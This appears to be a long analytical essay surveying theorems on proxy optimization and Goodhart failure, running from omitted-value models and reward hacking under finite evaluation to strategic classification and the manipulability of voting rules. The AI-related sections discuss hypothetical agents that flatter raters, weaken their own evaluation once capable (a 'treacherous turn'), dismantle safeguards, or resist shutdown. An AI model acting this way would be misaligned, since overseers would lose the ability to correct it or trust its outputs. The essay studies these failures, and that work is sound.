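A limit on optimization might still be wise. The paper argues that highly optimized agents could resist correction and that losing control of them would be irreversible, and even a modest chance of this could justify a lot of caution. But that case would rest on how harmful a mistake would be, because the theorems don't establish that strong Goodhart is the default. The paper also doesn't locate the breaking point, and a developer who can't locate it can't tell how early to stop optimizing. *Consequentialist Objectives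 and Catastrophe* instead uses an information-based argument for limits, which needs no assumption about tails. It constrains the agent by keeping the agent's choice of policy close to a uniform random draw.

### Noise that someone chooses

The theorems about light-tailed, independent errors describe regressional failure. Heavy-tailed errors lead to a form of extremal failure. In the power-law example, a designer who learned that high scorers are worth 0.93 on average at a threshold of 2 would be badly wrong to expect the same at a threshold of 100, even though the distribution of errors never changed. The theorems don't cover causal failure, because the designer in them never intervenes on a score.

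Adversarial failure falls outside these theorems for a different reason. The applicant chooses the error, so it isn't random. Suppose errors are standard normal and the designer accepts only scores of at least 10. An applicant worth −1 would get in by luck about twice in 10²⁸ attempts. But an applicant who knows the threshold and can fake the score will supply an error of 11 and get in every time. If the designer raises the threshold to 100, the applicant supplies 101. A light tail among honest errors gives no protection against this, however many of them the designer has measured.

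The theorems assume that the distribution of errors is fixed before selection begins, but this applicant chooses the error afterwards, in response to the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they considered no malicious player. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether attackers could insert data that makes a proxy's errors more heavy-tailed. In their worst case, the most extreme errors occur where the goal is lowest, much as they would if someone had successfully exploited the proxy. To predict such errors, a designer would have to know what the applicants want and what they can fake.

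## Theorems about omitted values and limited evaluation

The theorems about noise treat the gap between proxy and goal as random, but designers often know that their proxy leaves something out. A video site, for example, can count clicks but can hardly measure the health of its community. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what happens when a robot optimizes such a proxy.

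### Ignored features fall to their minimum

In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as ad revenue or community well-being. The goal rises whenever any feature rises. The proxy rises with each feature it includes and ignores at least one other. Each feature has a lower bound. Raising any feature uses resources, and the total used must stay within a fixed limit. The robot keeps changing the world, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

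Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every ignored feature is at its lower bound there. If an ignored feature were still above its lower bound, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since a feature can require so many resources and matter so little that minimizing it is right.

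Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a recommendation algorithm with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four scores, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, so the goal starts at 18. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20, and the algorithm may well pass through it. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which lowers the goal to 14.1. They found that the goal eventually fell below its starting value whichever two features they put in the proxy.

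The loss in this example is limited, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources again. Their second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of the goal, the set of affordable states that reach that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than the given level. If the condition holds and some ignored feature can fall far enough, the goal ends up below any given level. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources spent on a feature eventually adds almost nothing to the goal.

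In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is extremal failure through an insufficient model. The ignored features do little harm while they stay near their starting values, but the robot moves them far from those values. The theorem does not assume an adversary, since the robot's only aim is the proxy that the designer gave it.

### The starting point and the lower bound

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. The paper's example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The goal is to maximize x + y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and with neither feature below 0. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the designer therefore uses x alone as the proxy, the robot raises x to about 4.25 and lets y fall to 0.

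| Starting point (x, y) | Lowest possible y | Goal at the start | Goal after maximizing x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | −5 | 6 | −0.68 |

Most of the damage happens at the end. From (3, 3), the robot can first use up the spare resources, which raises x to 3.58 and the goal to 6.58. Raising x further to 4 lowers y from 3 to 2 and returns the goal to 6. Gaining the last quarter point of x lowers y from 2 to 0. If y can fall to −5, the robot gives up five more points of y to gain 0.07 of x.

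Compactness holds in all three rows, but in the second row the goal ends higher than it started. The lower bound on y stops the robot before it can do much harm. Compactness alone is too weak to guarantee a loss, because an ignored feature may not be able to fall far enough.

Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than 0, every feasible state is at least that good, and the feasible states extend without limit toward lower x and y because the definition of compactness ignores the features' lower bounds. Neth uses an S-shaped curve to map x + y to values between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of the states, so maximizing x is as bad an idea as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

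### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one ignored feature is above its minimum in every state that maximizes the goal. The first theorem then implies that the robot misses the best state. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance, because y is 3.32 in the best state.

An outcome that falls short of the best state can still be better than doing nothing, as it is from (2, 2), so Actual Balance compares the outcome with the status quo. It requires that some ignored feature is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. This holds at (3, 3), where the goal's value is 6, because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2), where the value is only 4. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number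 of publications. If its papers currently have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers would be as good, then maximizing publications will eventually leave the department worse off.

These conditions also depend on less information about the goal than compactness does. Compactness can hold for one numerical scale and fail for another that ranks all states identically, as the S-shaped curve showed. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

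Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. The first theorem describes the states the robot ends up in, and Actual Balance is the condition that all such states are worse than the current one. It also isn't a necessary condition. Suppose the proxy ignores two safety systems, either of which is enough to prevent accidents. Losing one would be an acceptable trade, but losing both would be a disaster. Neither system satisfies the condition on its own, yet the robot would still minimize both. I think the condition is useful mainly because it gives designers something to check, namely whether the proxy ignores anything they couldn't do without.

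Neth also separates two measures of loss. Compared with the best state, maximizing x loses 2.4 points, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much to find and maximize the true goal. Compared with the status quo, it loses 1.75 points when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2). All of these results are about the long run. They don't show how soon the goal starts to fall, because the model doesn't restrict the robot's route.

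### Changing the proxy before it fails

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer within the same model is a robot that leaves every ignored feature unchanged. Starting from (3, 3), it would raise x to 3.58, keep y at 3 and stop, with the goal at 6.58.

Another remedy is to let the designer change the proxy at regular intervals. This can't guarantee anything if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x before the designer reacts. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot gives up ignored features only when doing so increases the proxy. The designer can then include the features that currently add most to the goal per unit of resources. At (4, 2), for example, a small increase in y takes a quarter of the resources that the same increase in x would.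 If the designer makes y the proxy for a while, the robot might move to (3.5, 3.12), which raises the goal from 6 to 6.62. They prove that combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, and someone who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. A less demanding plan is to stop whenever things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the goal is rising or falling, but that can also be hard, because the harm may appear late or the goal may be falling for an unrelated reason. The plan also requires the robot to let itself be switched off.

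### Does strong optimization destroy whatever the proxy omits?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the strongest form of the idea that a sufficiently powerful AI system would destroy everything its objective leaves out. They call this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak version is that virtually any goal specification, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of ..." They take no position on whether it is true. The weak version is only about the limit of extreme optimization, so it could be true even if no real system ever came close to that limit.

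The argument they examine has four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Humans depend on their environment, so extreme disruption would kill them. An agent might also want to get rid of people because they would object.
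4. Restrictions on the agent won't prevent this. A powerful enough agent can work through people or other machines, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

The first three steps describe extremal failure and don't require an exploiter, except when an agent kills people because they would object. The fourth step is adversarial because the agent knows about the safeguards and works around them.

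Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model seems to support the second step, but it doesn't meet the conditions that Kovarik and colleagues set. They give the example of an argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. An inaccurate model can help settle whether this is right, but only if the Moon moves in the model. Similarly, a model for testing the first step can't treat human concerns as basic building blocks, because that step is about how hard those concerns are to define. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes community well-being as one of its numbers. A suitable model would also need an environment that the agent can take apart, an outcome that represents extinction, and at least one way around the restrictions. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve, and Kovarik and colleagues worry that current methods may be unable to assess the risk, whether or not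 it is real.

A more optimistic reply is that a robot can't vary the features freely. In the worlds that are easy to reach, many of the things people value occur together, so it's hard to raise one without raising the others. The more of them a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise those without also raising the rest. In Neth's example, suppose the robot starts at (3, 3) but can make x exceed y by only a limited amount.

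| Largest gap the robot can create | Final x | Final y | Final goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5.30 |
| No limit | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A robot that can separate the two features by less than 2 points improves on the status quo even though its proxy ignores y, but a more capable robot with the same proxy does harm. So at any level of capability, the designer can make some error without the robot doing harm, and this tolerable error shrinks as capability grows.

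The optimists add that more capable systems should be better at learning what people value. Suppose the proxy is x plus some fraction of y, and the robot can separate the features without limit. The goal ends at 6.47 if the fraction is one half, and at 6, where it started, if the fraction is one quarter. How far y could fall no longer matters, because lowering y now also lowers the proxy, and the robot stops when further reductions would not raise the proxy overall. In this example, an unlimited loss requires a proxy that gives a feature no weight, and merely getting the weights wrong is much less dangerous.

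This is a gap in the argument for extinction, because an "imperfect" proxy could either give y half its proper weight or omit it, and only omission leads to disaster here. But the gap offers little reassurance about learned objectives, which can be wrong in other ways. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes proxies that slightly reward a means to the goal as well as the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000 but is followed by about 1,000 steps in which the agent receives nothing, while the means gives a reward of 50 at every step. An agent that maximizes its average reward will stay at the means and never reach the goal. A small error is therefore enough to cause severe misalignment, even without an omitted value or an exploiter.

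*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is also pessimistic. It defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between two baselines. The first is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward and might rearrange the whole world to get it. The paper's case depends on the assumption that the second baseline is much worse than the first. That seems plausible for an agent that runs an energy grid, where random changes to the code would rarely pass review. But it is an assumption about the environment, and the optimists are in effect denying that real proxies are anywhere near arbitrary.

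The two sides can agree about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. They disagree about whether AI systems will become able to separate the things people value faster than they learn to value those things, and the theorem implies nothing about either speed.

### Effort goes where the evaluation is

So far the optimizer has carried out its instructions, but economists have long studied a related problem in which the optimizer is a person who responds to pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several tasks, workers shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. For example, a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. This is a mild form of adversarial failure, since the teacher has their own aims and knows what the bonus depends on but doesn't need to deceive anyone.

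*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this result to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent has partly internalized the designer's real objective, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation drives its behavior instead. The agent weights each evaluated dimension by a mixture of the evaluation's weight and the true weight, and each unevaluated dimension by only 1 − λ times its true weight.

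Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to spend on two equally important dimensions, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only the first dimension and gives that dimension its true weight.

| λ | Effort on the evaluated dimension | Effort on the other | Total quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
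| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

According to the paper's Proposition 1, the agent always puts too little effort into unevaluated dimensions, and total quality suffers. The proof works when every dimension receives some effort, as in the table. The paper also claims the result for cases in which some dimensions receive none, but it can fail there. If an unevaluated dimension matters so little that the ideal plan would neglect it too, the agent may do exactly what the designer wants. Minimal Balance rules out the same exception in Neth's work.

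The loss is also less severe than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Even as λ approaches 1, total quality in the example stays above 10. The agent fails to do something useful but doesn't use up anything that already existed.

The paper describes its axioms as undeniable, and one of them is that any evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality itself. This alone doesn't produce the distortion, because the designer's true objective is itself a single number, and an agent scored on that number would divide its effort perfectly. The distortion arises when the score doesn't respond to every dimension with the right weight. The proof assumes that the evaluation gives some dimensions no weight. That is very likely true in practice, but it is an empirical premise, and the paper's dismissal of a single overall score for an agent's whole performance seems too quick.

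The framework helps predict the direction of failure. For each dimension, it divides the weight the agent acts on by the true weight. A high ratio predicts too much effort on that dimension, and a low ratio too little. If human raters can't easily tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the agent will flatter people. The designer can calculate the reward model's weights directly but has to estimate the true ones from surveys or expert judgment, so errors in those estimates will carry over into the predictions.

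The paper also recommends improving coverage and internalization together because they are "complements", but its formula implies that they are substitutes, since better evaluation adds less quality when the agent has internalized more. In the table's example, also evaluating the second dimension would raise total quality by 3.2 when λ is 0.9 but by only 0.7 when λ is 0.5.

Proposition 2 is about AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. If the developer runs five checks per tool, coverage drops from 91 percent to 10 percent. The paper proves that coverage goes to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. It then concludes that the harm from reward hacking grows "without bound". That doesn't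 follow, because the proof relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls, and Proposition 1 doesn't establish that. In the 100-tool example, the unchecked 90 percent might be dimensions that hardly matter.

Both propositions require only that the agent behave as if it were maximizing the mixture of weights, not that it deliberately exploit its evaluation. Training could produce that behavior even in a system with no information about its evaluation. The failure resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's in that effort moves away from whatever the proxy omits.

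### When the agent can weaken the evaluation

Propositions 1 and 2 assume that the evaluation is fixed. The paper calls this the Goodhart regime and contrasts it with a Campbell regime, in which the agent spends some of its effort on making its work harder to assess. The Campbell regime would be adversarial failure in the full sense, because the agent benefits from the limits of the evaluation and acts to increase them.

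The paper offers only conjectures about this regime. The first is that below some threshold of capability, the agent puts all its effort into the task, because the first units of effort are extremely productive. Above the threshold, additional effort on the task achieves less and less, so the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. The second conjecture is that just above this threshold, making the agent more capable may leave the designer worse off. The paper compares this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. The agent's objective would stay the same as its capability grew.

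The paper argues for the threshold by comparing the two returns at low and high capability and inferring that they must cross somewhere in between. It acknowledges that they might cross several times, in which case there would be no single threshold. The paper also assumes that evaluation gets no better as agents become more capable. Its reason is that more capable agents produce more complicated work, which could make evaluation less accurate even if no agent wanted that. It is a further assumption that an agent would deliberately weaken its evaluation. Tampering by actual AI models would show that the Campbell regime exists, but not that there is a threshold.

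### Gaming or improvement

People who respond to an evaluation don't always make it worse. Suppose a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants find out. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that the effect depends on why contributions and skill are correlated. The company's rule will improve its applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely like to contribute, applicants will do extra work that teaches them nothing.

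Miller and colleagues define a rule's improvement as the average change in the true quality, here skill, once people have responded to the rule. The rule encourages improvement if average quality rises, and gaming otherwise. Intuition is a poor guide to which will happen. For example, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality is not a good way to raise productivity, although it sounds like one.

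Their main theorem is that anyone with a reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement can use it to discover causes. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two variables that have a direct causal link in an unknown direction, such as contributions and skill.
2. Imagine applicants who can change their contributions for free but find it too expensive to change anything else.
3. Ask the method for a rule that would make these applicants more skilled.
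4. If it finds one, contributions must affect skill. If it reports that none exists, skill must affect contributions.

Repeating this for each link reveals every link's direction. Observing how the variables are associated is generally not enough to determine these directions, so the method must contain causal knowledge from another source. The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which is true in many standard models but not all. Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are not impossible or even especially hard to compute. A designer can run experiments to identify causes and use the results.

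A test score doesn't cause skill, but rewarding it can still make people study, so ignoring every feature that doesn't cause skill can be a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, practice affects skill and skill affects the score, while the rule rewards only the score. The effect on skill depends on how hard it is to change practice and the score together. If practice makes it easier to raise the score, applicants practice more and become more skilled. In one numerical case, they raise their scores by 1.25 points and their skill by 0.75. If practice and test preparation compete for the same time, the same rule can lower skill by 0.75, much as Holmström and Milgrom would predict. The designer therefore has to know which changes people find difficult, as well as how the features affect one another.

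Early work on this problem assumed that people's true quality stays the same when they change their features, so every response is gaming. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption and proposes a learning algorithm that allows for both gaming and changes in true quality. This is more realistic, but the algorithm has to account for how people respond to a rule and how their responses change the outcome the rule is meant to predict.

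Miller and colleagues describe a causal failure. Their theorem applies only when people know the rule and respond to it, so the failure is often adversarial as well. But the applicants needn't intend any harm, and the company would make the same mistake if it assigned everyone open-source work itself, hoping to make them better engineers.

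## How often manipulable voting rules are manipulated

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees very little about large electorates. A thousand voters ranking four candidates can produce 24¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of preferences, a number with 1,381 digits, and the theorem would hold even if only one of those combinations let a voter gain by lying. Whether manipulability matters in practice depends on how many combinations do, how easily voters can recognize them, and whether voters then choose to lie.

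### Floors under the probability

Several mathematicians have turned the theorem into a claim about typical cases. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, assume that each voter is independently and equally likely to hold any ranking. They pick a voter at random and swap that voter's honest ballot for a random one. Let ε be the fraction of combinations of ballots on which we would have to change the winner to turn the rule into one of the theorem's exceptions, which are dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners. If the rule treats all candidates alike, the swap benefits the voter with probability at least Cε²/n, where n is the number of voters and C is a constant.

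The proof starts from a rule under which random lies rarely help. Under such a rule, the choice between A and B depends very little on where voters place C. We can use the rule to build a method that compares candidates two at a time and seldom produces a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A quantitative form of Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that any such method is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts the same candidate at the top or bottom. The original rule must therefore be close to one of the exceptions.

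Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, cover four or more candidates. For a rule that treats candidates alike, they prove that some voter can gain by lying in at least this fraction of all combinations:

10⁻⁴ × ε² × n⁻³ × q⁻³⁰

Here q is the number of candidates and ε is the distance from a dictatorship. With 1,000 voters and 4 candidates, n³ is 10⁹ and q³⁰ is about 10¹⁸, so the bound is about 10⁻³¹ × ε². (For an ordinary rule such as plurality, ε is roughly three quarters here, so it barely affects the result.)

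This number is a lower bound, not an estimate. The same paper proves a second bound, which is tighter for fewer than 20 candidates but shrinks faster as candidates are added. For the same election, the second bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ × ε², more than a thousand trillion times as high, solely because the method of proof is different.

Both bounds require a rule that treats candidates equally. Most common rules break ties in a way that treats voters equally, and for many numbers of voters and candidates no rule can do both, so in those cases the bounds don't apply to these common rules. Mossel and Rácz (2018) remove the requirement in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. Their lower bound for 1,000 voters and 4 candidates is about 10⁻³⁴⁰ × ε¹⁵. They write that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimize them.

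These theorems are more informative about large electorates than about any particular election. If only one combination of rankings let a voter gain by lying, its share of all combinations would fall by a factor of 24 with every additional voter. Isaksson and colleagues' lower bound on that share falls by a factor of only 8 when the number of voters doubles. So no reasonable rule can make opportunities for manipulation disappear exponentially fast as the electorate grows, at least when all rankings are equally likely.

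### Single voters and coalitions

Upper bounds are much closer to the real frequency. Under plurality, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, a single voter can change the result only if the leading candidates are tied or almost tied. If voters choose between two candidates at random, the candidates tie about 2.5 percent of the time with 1,000 voters and about 0.25 percent of the time with 100,000. The chance of a tie shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, because the typical margin grows in proportion to √n.

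Xia (2023) proves in *The Impact of a Coalition* that many common rules behave this way. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance that some coalition of at most B of the n voters can gain by lying is of order B/√n, until it levels off at a constant. For a single voter among 1,000, this is about 3 percent, up to a constant factor. The lower bound of 10⁻³¹ is correct but far below the rate for these rules.

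Each additional member adds about the same amount to a coalition's chances until it has about √n members, where n is the number of voters. That is 1,000 people in an electorate of a million (0.1 percent) and 5 in a committee of 25 (20 percent), so a larger electorate requires a larger coalition but a smaller share of the voters. Coalitions are much less likely to succeed at more ambitious manipulation, such as making the last-placed candidate win. Xia shows that under Borda and similar scoring rules, the chance of this is of the order of (B/√n)^(q−1), where B is the coalition's size and q is the number of candidates. With four candidates and a coalition a tenth the size of √n, that chance is around 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for manipulation of any kind.

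These results depend on how voters' preferences vary. Random rankings make almost every election close. If each of 100,000 voters instead has a 51 percent chance of preferring the first candidate, the chance of a tie falls from 0.25 percent to about 5 in a trillion. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no lower bound can hold for every distribution of preferences, because a distribution might include only combinations in which nobody can gain by manipulating the vote. Xia also considers an adversary who can alter a fixed percentage of the ballots before the coalition acts. The worst-case chance of manipulation then no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

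### Does difficult computation protect honest voting?

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed a different kind of protection. If voters can't work out which lie would help them, they may as well be honest. They showed that for one voting rule, finding a helpful lie is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Bartholdi and Orlin soon proved the same for single transferable vote, which is called instant-runoff voting (IRV) when there is only one winner. IRV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices.

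The difficulty for a single voter comes from having many candidates. With 4 candidates, a voter can try all 24 rankings, but with 20 there are more than two million trillion. Even then, NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so a rule could be NP-hard to manipulate and still be easy to manipulate in 99 elections out of 100. According to Isaksson and colleagues, Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper was among those showing that manipulation is easy on average for certain classes of rules.

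Isaksson and colleagues conclude from their theorem that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely." A voter can try random changes to a ballot, and the chance of success shrinks only polynomially with the numbers of voters and candidates. But for 1,000 voters and 4 candidates, the theorem guarantees only about one success in 10²⁰ random attempts. Friedgut and colleagues add that real votes are far from uniform, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a helpful lie efficiently.

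Experiments provide better evidence. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) used a computer to find a ballot that would elect a chosen candidate, given all the other ballots, or to prove that there was none. The best upper bound on the work for an earlier algorithm grew as 1.62ᵐ, where m is the number of candidates, which is more than 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. When Walsh held the number of voters fixed and added candidates, the work grew roughly as 1.008ᵐ, which is less than 3 for 128 candidates.

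The slowest cases had many voters and many candidates. With 128 of each, the average search took 177 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, compared with 6,538 seconds for the earlier algorithm. In such elections, a single voter was also very unlikely to change the result. Walsh found similar results with correlated votes and with samples from two real decisions: ten teams of scientists ranking 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft, and a university committee choosing whom to hire.

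Manipulations by coalitions were no harder to find. When all the members cast the same ballot, a coalition of about √n voters could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time, and the search was easier for larger coalitions. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) reports similar success under the Borda count, where simple step-by-step algorithms often found the best possible coalition strategy.

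So computation was already a weak barrier to manipulation in 2010, and computing power has become much cheaper since. But Walsh's manipulator knew every other ballot. Rosa's strategic ballot in the earlier Borda example would have backfired if the other two voters had ranked the candidates differently, and no amount of computing power would have let her predict their votes. Faster computers help manipulators mainly when they have data for predicting the other ballots.

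### Ballots from real elections and movie ratings

Real ballots show how often voters' honest preferences make manipulation possible. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) counts an election as manipulable if a group of voters of any size could change their ballots and elect a candidate they all prefer to the winner under honest voting, while everyone else still votes honestly.

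Durand explains the differences between rules with a simple model in which a fraction θ of voters hold the same ranking and the rest hold random ones. Suppose 1,000 voters choose among four candidates by plurality, and θ is 10 percent. If A is first in the shared ranking, A gets 100 first choices from that group and 225 from the other voters, for a total of 325. About 450 voters prefer B to A, and if they all vote for B, B wins. If θ is 30 percent, A has 475 first choices and only 350 voters prefer B, so B loses even if they all vote for B. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible when θ is below a threshold, here 20 percent, and almost never possible above it.

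Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calculates such thresholds for all the standard rules that use rankings. Some of them are as follows:

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRV | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality, then a runoff between the top two | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Maximin (best worst result against any single rival) | 14% | 14% | 14% |
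| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Black (the candidate who beats every rival one-on-one, or the Borda winner if there is none) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 73% |
| Veto (fewest last places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A lower threshold is better, because the rule becomes safe with less agreement among voters. IRV is safe in this model as soon as voters agree at all, because one candidate then has an above-average share of first choices whichever rivals remain (more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on). Suppose a coalition wants to replace this candidate, A, with B. Its members already rank B above A, so while B is still in the race, none of A's first choices come from them. They therefore can't push A's share below average, and IRV never eliminates a candidate with an above-average share.

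One of Durand's examples has 11 voters. Five rank the candidates B, A, C, four rank them A, C, B, and two rank them C, A, B. Plurality elects B if everyone votes honestly, but the two voters who like C best can elect A by voting for A instead. Under IRV, honest votes eliminate C first, and A then beats B by 6 votes to 5. B's five supporters can't change this, because they have already put B first. Most people would also call the dishonest result under plurality better than the honest one, since A beats both rivals one-on-one.

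Durand then tested the rules on two datasets. The Netflix data come from users' movie ratings, with 3 to 11 movies as the candidates. The FairVote data come from 162 American political elections that used IRV. Durand made several versions of each election by breaking ties and completing partial rankings at random, which produced about 11,000 profiles for Netflix and 10,000 for FairVote.

In the Netflix data, IRV was manipulable in fewer than 12 percent of profiles for every number of candidates, while Veto was manipulable in nearly all of them. The ranking of the rules by manipulability largely matched the model's predictions in both datasets, except for Coombs (which eliminates candidates by their last places) and Bucklin (which compares median ranks). This agreement is the most useful result because the model uses only the number of candidates and Durand didn't fit it to the data.

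The absolute rates were much lower in the FairVote data. Some profiles have a candidate whom, for every pair of rivals, more than half of the voters prefer to both. This was true of 41 percent of FairVote profiles but only 7 percent of Netflix profiles. A rule that always elects a candidate who beats every rival one-on-one can't be manipulated in these profiles, so it can be manipulated in at most 59 percent of FairVote profiles and 93 percent of Netflix profiles. Earlier simulations on the same data found that Black came close to both limits and that approval voting exceeded them. So even in the less manipulable dataset, a group that was well-organized enough could have changed the result under several respectable rules in more than half of the profiles.

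Neither dataset is ideal. Netflix users weren't voting in an election, although they had a reason to rate honestly because their ratings determined which movies Netflix recommended to them. Many FairVote ballots ranked only about three candidates, and the rest of the ranking was filled in at random. The rates also depend on the generous definition of a coalition. In the plurality example with θ at 10 percent, B starts with about 225 first choices and needs more than 325, so about 100 voters have to switch from their favorites to B together, while nobody who prefers A to B responds.

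Some of these plans are also much harder to carry out than others. Suppose five candidates compete under plurality with a runoff, and 5 percent of 1,000 voters share a ranking with A first. A has 240 first choices, and 475 voters prefer B to A. A would beat B in a runoff, so these 475 voters have to keep A out of the runoff by getting both B and C past 240 votes. C already has 95 votes from other voters, so more than 240 of the 475 must vote for B and more than 145 must vote for C. If too many vote for B, C falls short. Someone has to decide who votes for whom, and those who vote for C have to trust the rest. Durand acknowledges that critics object to the measure on these grounds.

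### From possible to actual strategy

Voters may not use an opportunity to manipulate an election, and even strategic voters may have no reason to lie. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, a 2013 study of a Japanese general election, Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe compared similar municipalities in different electoral districts. Honest voters should vote in much the same way across these municipalities, while strategic voters should respond to which local candidates have a chance. Kawai and Watanabe estimated that between 63 and 85 percent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of those voted for someone other than their favorite.

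Most strategic voters vote honestly because their favorite already has a chance of winning. A low rate of misreporting is therefore poor evidence that voters are committed to honesty. If the rule or the candidates changed so that lying helped them more often, the same voters might lie much more.

German elections fit this pattern. Each voter casts one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, so researchers can look for people who support a small party but vote for a different party's local candidate. Estimates put the share of strategic voters at around 30 percent. The share fell to 9 percent where the only local contenders came from parties that weren't allied with the voter's own, and it rose to about 45 percent in one contentious year.

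Most of this behavior isn't manipulation in the theorem's sense, which requires one voter's lie to change the winner. That almost never happens in a national election. People who abandon a hopeless candidate act as an informal coalition, coordinating mostly through opinion polls. In Canada's 2015 election, websites collected enough strategic-voting pledges in at least two close districts to account for the winner's margin. The simplest strategy, in which everyone switches to the stronger of two acceptable candidates, needs very little coordination, but it is hard to imagine polls alone being enough to organize the divided coalition in the runoff example.

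Manipulability can matter even when nobody manipulates. Durand notes that honest voters may regret their ballots if they later learn that they could have got a better result by lying, and that this could weaken their trust in the election.

### School choice in Boston

In school choice, a participant can benefit from lying without being part of a coalition. Until 2005, Boston assigned children to public schools using what economists call the Boston mechanism. Each school first considered only the children whose families had ranked it first, and used priorities such as living nearby to choose among them. It then offered any remaining places to those who had ranked it second, and so on.

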